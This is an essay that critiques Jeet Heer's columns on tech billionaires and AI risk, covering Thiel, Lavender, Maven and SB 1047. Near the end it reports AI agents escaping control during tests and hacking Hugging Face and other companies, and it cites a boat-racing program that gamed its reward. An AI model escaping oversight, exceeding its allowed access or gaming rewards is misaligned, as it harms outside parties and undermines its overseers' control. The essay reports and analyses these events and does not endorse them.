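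The donors may also have been asking for something Harris already wanted. Truthdig's *Beware Silicon Valley's 2012 Nostalgia* cites a New York Times report that she had privately expressed scepticism about Khan's broad view of antitrust, which makes it hard to prove that donations changed her mind.

Heer made the general point more clearly in February 2025, after Ken Martin, the new chair of the Democratic National Committee, said the party would take money from "good billionaires" but not bad ones. In *The Democrats' Choice*, Heer (2025) answers that Republicans draw the same distinction but disagree about which billionaires are good. He thinks the real question is whether a few people should have so much more political influence than everyone else. That question applies to Hoffman as much as to Musk, and it is consistent with treating billionaires as symptoms rather than monsters.

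### Thiel's stagnation thesis

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, argues that Western scientific, economic and cultural progress has slowed since the 1970s. He discussed this stagnation thesis with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025, and Heer replied four days later in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* (2025).

Thiel had hoped that Trump would at least start a conversation about stagnation, but he told Douthat this had been "a preposterous fantasy". He also claimed some success with his peers. In the part of the interview that New Savanna (2025) reproduces, he recalls debating Eric Schmidt of Google in 2012, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in 2013 and Jeff Bezos of Amazon in 2014. Heer quotes him as saying that all three have since "updated and adjusted" to varying degrees, and that this is "deeply linked" to Silicon Valley's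 move away from the Democrats.

Heer largely accepts this, writing that Thiel's peers "seem to have been won over". His only evidence is Thiel's word, and Thiel has every reason to think himself influential. Andreessen's April 2020 essay "It's Time to Build", which called for a revival of American industry, offers some outside support in his case. But the pandemic is an obvious alternative explanation, since the country had just run short of masks.

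Heer doesn't deny the stagnation, but he prefers the explanations of two Marxist historians, Eric Hobsbawm and Robert Brenner. In Brenner's account, German and Japanese manufacturers caught up with American ones in the 1960s, but the older firms kept their factories open. The world then had too much capacity, so profits fell and companies invested less. Heer adds that American elites responded by rolling back labour's gains, empowering finance and moving industry abroad.

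Thiel told Douthat that progress stopped around the time of Woodstock, when "the hippies won". Heer replies that Richard Nixon won, followed by Reagan and Thatcher, who cut taxes and deregulated without ending the stagnation. This is a good reply, but Heer goes too far in saying that Thiel's side has had everything it wanted, because the deregulation of those years did more for banks and airlines than for nuclear power or new drugs.

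France is a better test of Thiel's story. It had its own counterculture, built dozens of nuclear reactors after 1974 anyway, and still grew more slowly than before. Brenner's theory fits a slowdown that hit most rich countries at once, but it is less helpful in explaining why there should be fewer great discoveries, the question that interests Thiel most.

Heer also chose an easy version of the thesis to attack. In an earlier interview with UnHerd, Thiel blamed stagnation on the West's abandonment of growth as a goal, which he thought had led to "something like a societal and cultural lockdown". One can debate that claim separately from any claim about Woodstock. Heer had praised Fredric Jameson for absorbing what was true in rival systems, but here he accepted what was true only in the left-wing version of the idea.

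Other critics doubt that there was any stagnation. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025) argues that small advances combine into large ones, such as the internet and AI. Thiel admitted to Douthat that it is hard to weigh progress in cancer research against progress in string theory. He thought AI, like the internet in the late 1990s, was a big change that might not be enough to end the stagnation, though he saw little else that could.

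Thiel's remarks on the Antichrist also concern AI. The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* quotes him as saying that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking about "existential risk nonstop". In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, the investor Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel and is sympathetic to him, explains that Thiel thinks people's usual answer to dangers such as AI, climate change and pandemics is a single world government. Thiel fears that such a government would promise safety and bring technology to a halt.

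Heer leaves this out and tells readers that Thiel calls the climate activist Greta Thunberg the Antichrist. But in the words Heer quotes, Thiel says that someone like Thunberg is "far more likely" than a mad scientist to take over the world. The claim is still strange, but it is part of an argument against global regulation of AI, and that argument deserves an answer. One answer is that countries have agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere and phase out ozone-destroying chemicals, and no world government followed.

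### Whether billionaires have given up on humanity

Heer's most serious charge is that Thiel and his friends are "sick of the human species". Douthat had suggested that some people in AI hope to create a successor species or merge minds with machines, and asked whether Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated long enough for Douthat to remark on it. When Douthat asked directly whether humanity should survive, Thiel said yes, and added that he would like people to "radically solve these problems".

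Heer quotes Thiel's whole exchange with Douthat, including Thiel's yes. Commonweal reads it more mildly, as a wish to transcend the body's limits, while Tech Policy Press says transhumanists like Thiel want to create a new species to rule the world. Much depends on what counts as human. If medicine let people live for 500 years, most of us would still call them human, but we might not say the same of software with a copy of their memories. Thiel didn't tell Douthat where he draws the line, and his hesitation is a fair reason for worry.

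The evidence about other billionaires is much weaker. Heer mentions that Mark Zuckerberg now gives to scientific research rather than to the poor, and that Jeff Bezos held an extravagant wedding in Venice, but neither example suggests that the man is tired of humanity.

Heer also treats Mars as an escape route for the rich. But Thiel told Douthat that Musk stopped believing in Mars as a political project in 2024, because he realized the American government and "woke" AI would follow him there. If this is true, it helps explain why Musk spent so much on that year's U.S. election.

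### Explaining the turn

The tech right, meaning the technology investors and executives who have moved towards Trump and the Republicans, is a small group in a Democratic region. The New York Review of Books noted that Joe Biden won over 72 per cent of the vote in Santa Clara County in 2020. In *Donald Trump's Billionaire Boys Club* (2024), Heer cites a Forbes count of 81 billionaires backing Harris and 52 backing Trump. But billionaires supplied about a third of Trump's funding and only 6 per cent of hers.

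By the next election, the very rich had shifted towards the Republicans. Fortune (2026), citing the progressive group Americans for Tax Fairness, reported that about 79 per cent of the money from the 50 biggest-spending billionaire families had gone to Republicans by 1 March. That figure covers every industry, and Musk's spending alone greatly affects such totals.

In the 2024 column, Heer attributes the rich men's support for Trump to greed and fear. Trump would renew the 2017 tax cuts, and he punished his enemies. These motives probably explain why many of them kept quiet, but not who changed sides, since Hoffman would have benefited from the same tax cuts as Thiel.

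Andreessen gave his own reasons in July 2024, on a podcast with his business partner Ben Horowitz. They complained about Biden's treatment of crypto companies, his rules for AI and his plan to tax the unrealized gains of people worth over $100 million. If a founder's shares rose from $200 million to $300 million, a 25 per cent tax on the gain would be $25 million, even if the founder had sold nothing. The plan was less dangerous to start-ups than this example makes it sound, because people whose wealth was mostly in private companies could put off much of the tax.

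Andreessen later said that Biden officials had told him in a private meeting not to bother funding AI start-ups, because the government would allow only a few large companies. In January 2025 he told Douthat that Democrats had also broken an old bargain, in which founders got rich, gave their money away and were admired for it. Luigi Zingales, a host of Chicago Booth's *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?*, remembers Andreessen as "a square Democrat" who had financed Barack Obama. But Andreessen had already backed a Republican before 2024, supporting Mitt Romney in 2012.

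Most of these reasons involve money, because Andreessen's firm invests in both crypto and AI. Heer discussed the crypto money with the journalist Jacob Silverman in *How Crypto Corruption Took Over Washington* (2025). Silverman claims that crypto has "infiltrated American politics" despite being "a relative flop commercially". In his introduction to the episode, Heer attributes this to "tens of billions in campaign donations", which cannot be right, because all 2024 federal campaigns together cost about $16 billion.

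Antitrust explains less of the turn to Trump, because Khan annoyed investors in both parties, and JD Vance, Thiel's protégé and Trump's running mate, had praised her work a few months before joining the ticket.

Friendship and gossip also played a part. Andreessen helped set up private group chats that grew quickly during the pandemic, according to Semafor's *The group chats that changed America*. The conservative activist Christopher Rufo said he joined them "to radicalize tech elites". emptywheel's *And then the Russian Apologists Left, Complaining about TDS* objects that Semafor let Rufo play the "triumphalist tour guide". Rufo did have reason to exaggerate his success.

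Heer's colleague Chris Lehmann mocked the chats in *The Group Chat From Hell Has Been Exposed* (2025) and then joined Heer on *The Secret Clubhouse for Reactionary Plutocrats* (2025). Heer says in his introduction that these wealthy men are becoming "open supporters of autocracy". That is a stronger claim than Rufo's, and private complaints about wokeness are not enough to establish it.

In July 2025 Heer interviewed Eoin Higgins for *How the Tech Billionaires Bought Radical Journalists*. Higgins claims in his book *Owned* that right-wing tech billionaires bought some of the left's loudest voices. Matt Taibbi, one of the journalists the book discusses, has sued Higgins, as Krugman notes in *Talking With Eoin Higgins*.

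Some writers think ideology matters more than any of this. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) argues that Thiel, Musk and Andreessen believe they have superior judgement, and despise liberals who enjoy the benefits of civilization while condemning the dirty work behind it. This explanation fits Thiel best, because he backed Trump in 2016, when it was risky and most of his peers would not, and years before Khan or Biden's AI rules could have given him a motive. Andreessen complains mostly about particular policies of the Biden years, and those complaints largely explain when he turned to Trump.

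Heer has explained Bezos's conduct in two ways. In October 2024, when The Washington Post dropped its endorsement of Harris shortly before the election, he thought Bezos, its owner, was acting from "naked self-interest". Eight months later, he listed Bezos among the people Thiel had won over. The first explanation is better because Bezos had a new reason to fear Trump that October, whereas he had already debated stagnation with Thiel ten years earlier.

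## AI hype and AI doom, 2023–2026

Heer came late to AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but he spent the next few years mostly on Trump, Gaza and the Democrats. The Nation's podcast *The Time of Monsters with Jeet Heer* released about a hundred episodes between May 2022 and January 2025. Their topics include Star Wars, car dealers and Trump's dislike of sharks, but no episode seems to be about AI. Heer came closer to the subject in June 2025, when he wrote about Thiel's hesitation over whether the human race should survive.

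There is little record of Heer's views on chatbots or a possible AI bubble. Nearly everything he is known to have argued about AI is in one column from October 2026.

Other writers on the left had covered the subject for years. Michael Klare warned in The Nation in July 2023 that the future of AI was war. The following February, Lossin and Resnikoff (2024) argued in the same magazine that crediting a new tool with the power to change the world inflates its influence, which suits the entrepreneurs who sell it. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse* argues that the real danger to jobs comes from a bubble inflated by hype, not from automation. Heer's column is about killing, so its argument does not depend on any forecast about share prices.

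### The column of October 2026

*The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* (Heer, 2026) opens with the researcher Jacob Coxon's announcement on X, on 8 September 2026, that he was leaving Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and of "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

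Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, said Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, which is much more pessimistic than Toby Ord's one in ten over a century. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and was not clearly on track to find one.

Heer says the industry conjures up these nightmares. That is an odd description of Coxon, who resigned in protest from a leading AI company. Heer usually asks what a thinker stands to lose, and Coxon's loss of his job counts in his favour. Hubinger told the public that his employer did not know how to make its future product safe. Companies may still benefit from sounding powerful, but neither man's warning is a good example of marketing.

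Heer then describes how an AI might cause the extinction, by hacking nuclear weapons, developing viruses or shutting down the infrastructure people depend on. He says some of these scenarios resemble *The Terminator*, with a machine that becomes conscious and wants to be free of its makers. But the researchers' argument doesn't require either. The boat-racing program that collected points instead of finishing the race had neither consciousness nor a wish for freedom. The researchers fear that a much more capable system will pursue a slightly wrong goal just as single-mindedly.

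To show that the public shares the fear, Heer cites the data scientist David Shor, who reported that 64 per cent of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". Someone who thinks extinction very improbable could still agree that AI *could* pose a threat, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people share Hubinger's expectation.

Heer next turns to two sceptics from opposite ends of politics. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. On this theory, Anthropic frightens politicians into writing rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Sacks made the accusation in October 2025, almost a year before Coxon resigned, so he was not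 answering Coxon or Hubinger.

The other sceptic is Richard Seymour, a Marxist writer who had discussed Britain's economic crisis on Heer's podcast in 2022. In a Jacobin article, Seymour used the term "tech fetishism" for crediting machines with human agency. Karl Marx used "fetishism" to describe how a price looks like a natural property of a thing when it reflects relations between people. Seymour thinks talk of rogue AI similarly makes the aims of owners and generals look like the aims of a machine. Heer calls this argument astute, but only reports what Sacks said.

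Heer concludes from Seymour's point that speculation about AI escaping control "helps us avoid thinking about" AI that does exactly what its masters want. He says the killer robots already exist and have helped to commit genocide "because they followed human orders".

Heer likes to trace supposedly new ideas to older sources, and the idea in his column also has one. World Politics Review's *The Real 'Killer Robots' Are Already Here—and They're Us* made nearly the same point in 2024. Two and a half weeks before Heer's column, Klein (2026), who wrote *The Shock Doctrine*, recommended a documentary about "the AI-enabled apocalypse" and said it was set in the present.

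### Lavender

The film was *NAZA*, by the Israeli directors Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor. It grew partly out of an investigation that Abraham published on 3 April 2024 in +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him about Lavender, a program the army used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people to score each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on data about known militants. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise a person's score. In the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects.

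The army had previously limited such lists to senior commanders, since intelligence officers took a long time to confirm each name. After 7 October it wanted to target junior militants too, and there were far too many to check by hand. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly making sure it was a man. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was wrong about one time in ten.

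A second program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a marked man entered his family's home. Heer quotes Abraham's finding that the army systematically bombed these men at home, usually at night with their families present. Two of the officers said the rules allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander.

The Israeli army denied much of this. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It said that analysts must examine each target independently and that officers must weigh the expected civilian harm before each strike. It rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

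The army's statement and the officers' accounts agree that a person had to approve each target, but they disagree about whether that approval was a meaningful check. Official procedures cannot resolve the disagreement, because Abraham's sources were describing how people applied those procedures under pressure. He has since found more witnesses. Kampmark (2026), in *The Language of Extermination*, reports that *NAZA* draws on interviews with 24 military and intelligence personnel, whom the directors filmed on Tel Aviv rooftops at night with their voices altered. *NAZA* takes its title from the Hebrew military term for collateral damage. Outsiders cannot cross-examine the anonymous witnesses, but 24 accounts are harder to dismiss than the earlier six.

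The film won a special jury prize at Venice, where it received a 25-minute ovation, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli-made Gaza documentary wins Venice special jury prize* (2026). It was less welcome in Israel, where a Jerusalem Post opinion piece, *'NAZA' film at Venice Festival exposes the IDF's struggle*, complains that the directors did little to avoid the title's resemblance to another word, presumably "Nazi".

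If the officers are right, Lavender is a good example for Heer, because people wrote the rules that allowed so many civilian deaths, and a more accurate program would have changed little. Suppose the army bombs a hundred people whom Lavender lists as junior militants. With an error rate of one in ten, about ten of them are not militants, which is terrible. But the rules would allow up to 1,500 civilian deaths in those strikes even if every name on the list were correct.

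Heer's phrase "killer robots" fits less well. IPS's *Killer Robots* (2025) uses it for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator, and gives Lavender's 37,000 names as an example. But Lavender produced a list, and soldiers approved the strikes. Lavender also has little in common with the systems Coxon fears. It sorts people by their data, as a bank's software sorts loan applicants. The Israeli army built it for its own use, so closing Anthropic would not affect it.

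As for genocide, a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed it in Gaza. Israel rejects the finding.

### The school in Minab

A second case comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. That November, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran War Was Betrayed by AI* that a system called Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir, the company Thiel co-founded, supplies Maven. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

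It is still unclear how much AI contributed. American officials have told reporters that the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

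Palantir's denial and the officials' account could both be true. If an old record lists a school as a military building, software that passes the record on quickly is working as designed. But that speed may leave nobody time to notice the mistake. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about one every minute and a half. Different teams can check targets at the same time, so each target may have got more than ninety seconds, but the pace makes the officials' complaint about over-reliance plausible.

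### Does fear of extinction distract people?

Many critics share Heer's view that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography among the harms that deserve attention instead. Paris Marx (2026) discussed the same argument with Eryk Salvaggio in *Don't Fear the "Rogue" AI*, a podcast episode that The Nation published on 30 November.

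The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in a 2025 PNAS paper, *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In every condition, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

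This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people have a fixed amount of worry and fear of extinction uses it up. But Heer is complaining about "political discourse", and newspapers have limited front-page space and senators have limited time. A survey that asks about both dangers can't show which one a newspaper would have put on its front page.

The events of September 2026 are mixed evidence. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, Merchant (2026) says that people who rarely discussed AI kept asking him, after Coxon resigned, whether it was going to kill them. *NAZA* won its prize at Venice the same week, so the two stories competed for attention, though the film still drew notice. Merchant doesn't believe AI will exterminate humanity, but he thinks the fear may strengthen the movement against big technology companies, which is nearly the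 opposite of Heer's view.

If extinction were crowding out other subjects in politics, we would also expect legislators to have done a lot about it, but Bernie Sanders complained in The Nation that Congress had done "virtually nothing" about AI. Military AI escapes regulation because governments exempt their own armies, not because extinction crowds it out. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

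### Do the companies want to be regulated?

Sacks's charge is easier to check, because the companies had a chance to support regulation in California in 2024. A state bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of AI models with training costs above $100 million to write and follow safety plans. The state could have sued if a developer's failure to do so led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

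OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Andreessen's investment firm. The Nation published two articles supporting it in August 2024. The law professor Lawrence Lessig was struck that such a modest bill could frighten such large companies. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued that AI executives ask for regulation but stop asking when somebody tries to regulate them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the Senate in 2023 that the government should license powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

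Most of the industry therefore did the opposite of what the capture theory predicts. A defender of the theory could say that the companies were holding out for federal rules they hoped to shape, and OpenAI did argue that the federal government should handle the matter. But under that defense, both supporting and opposing a bill would be evidence of capture, so the theory would explain very little.

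Anthropic, the company Sacks named, is a harder case. It asked for changes that weakened the bill, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After the legislature made many of them, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This behavior is consistent with a company trying to shape its own regulation, but also with one that wanted a workable law. The bill would have done little to protect Anthropic from new rivals, because it exempted a start-up spending $20 million on a model.

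Sacks also has a financial interest, because he invests in technology companies. The Nation described him as one of Silicon Valley's plutocrats in its summary of a November 2022 episode of Heer's podcast. Anyone who distrusts fear of AI because Anthropic profits from it has equal reason to distrust calm about AI when an investor profits from it.

### Obedient and disobedient machines

Heer's contrast between speculative dangers and real ones was already out of date when he published it. A month earlier, the same magazine had published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which described a series of incidents that summer. OpenAI reported in July that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped its control during a test and hacked the website of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its agents had hacked four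 companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had taken harmful actions against people outside a test.

These incidents show that machines now act against their makers' wishes in reality as well as in films, so the choice Heer offers between an imaginary danger and a real one is misleading. Still, nobody died in them, and Heer could fairly reply that Lavender's victims did. Hacking a website is also far less serious than extinction.

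According to the officers, Lavender mostly did what the army intended. Heer's example shows that alignment is not enough to make AI safe, because an "obedient" AI that perfectly serves a cruel policy is perfectly aligned with the people who made it. Many alignment researchers would agree and call this the problem of misuse, but the point is still useful for anyone who thinks technical work alone will make AI safe.

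People often confuse this complaint with another one. If the police arrest the wrong man because a face-recognition camera misidentified him, the camera doesn't work. A camera that reliably identifies everyone who attended a protest works very well, and it serves the government. Better engineering would fix the first problem but make the second camera more dangerous.

Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), by Branko Marcetic, has nearly the same title as Heer's column but emphasizes the first complaint. Marcetic thinks that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready. This is too dismissive as a general judgement on AI in late 2026, since a system that can break into several companies is plainly very capable. His narrower point still holds, because a system that excels at hacking can misidentify militants.

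Heer makes the second complaint, that AI serves the powerful. His argument doesn't depend on AI being weak, and it is unusually durable for a criticism of AI because each improvement in the technology gives him more to worry about. His view is also closer to Coxon's than he seems to notice, since both think a few companies and governments are gaining a power that nobody else can check.

Some researchers have worked on both dangers for years. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues warned that humanity could lose control of AI, and said that society need not choose between dealing with present harms and preparing for later ones. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has long warned that AI could escape human control, also helped make *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film about tiny drones that use face recognition to hunt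 people down. He wants a treaty against weapons that select and kill people without human involvement. Such a treaty might not have covered Lavender, because an officer spent 20 seconds reviewing each name.
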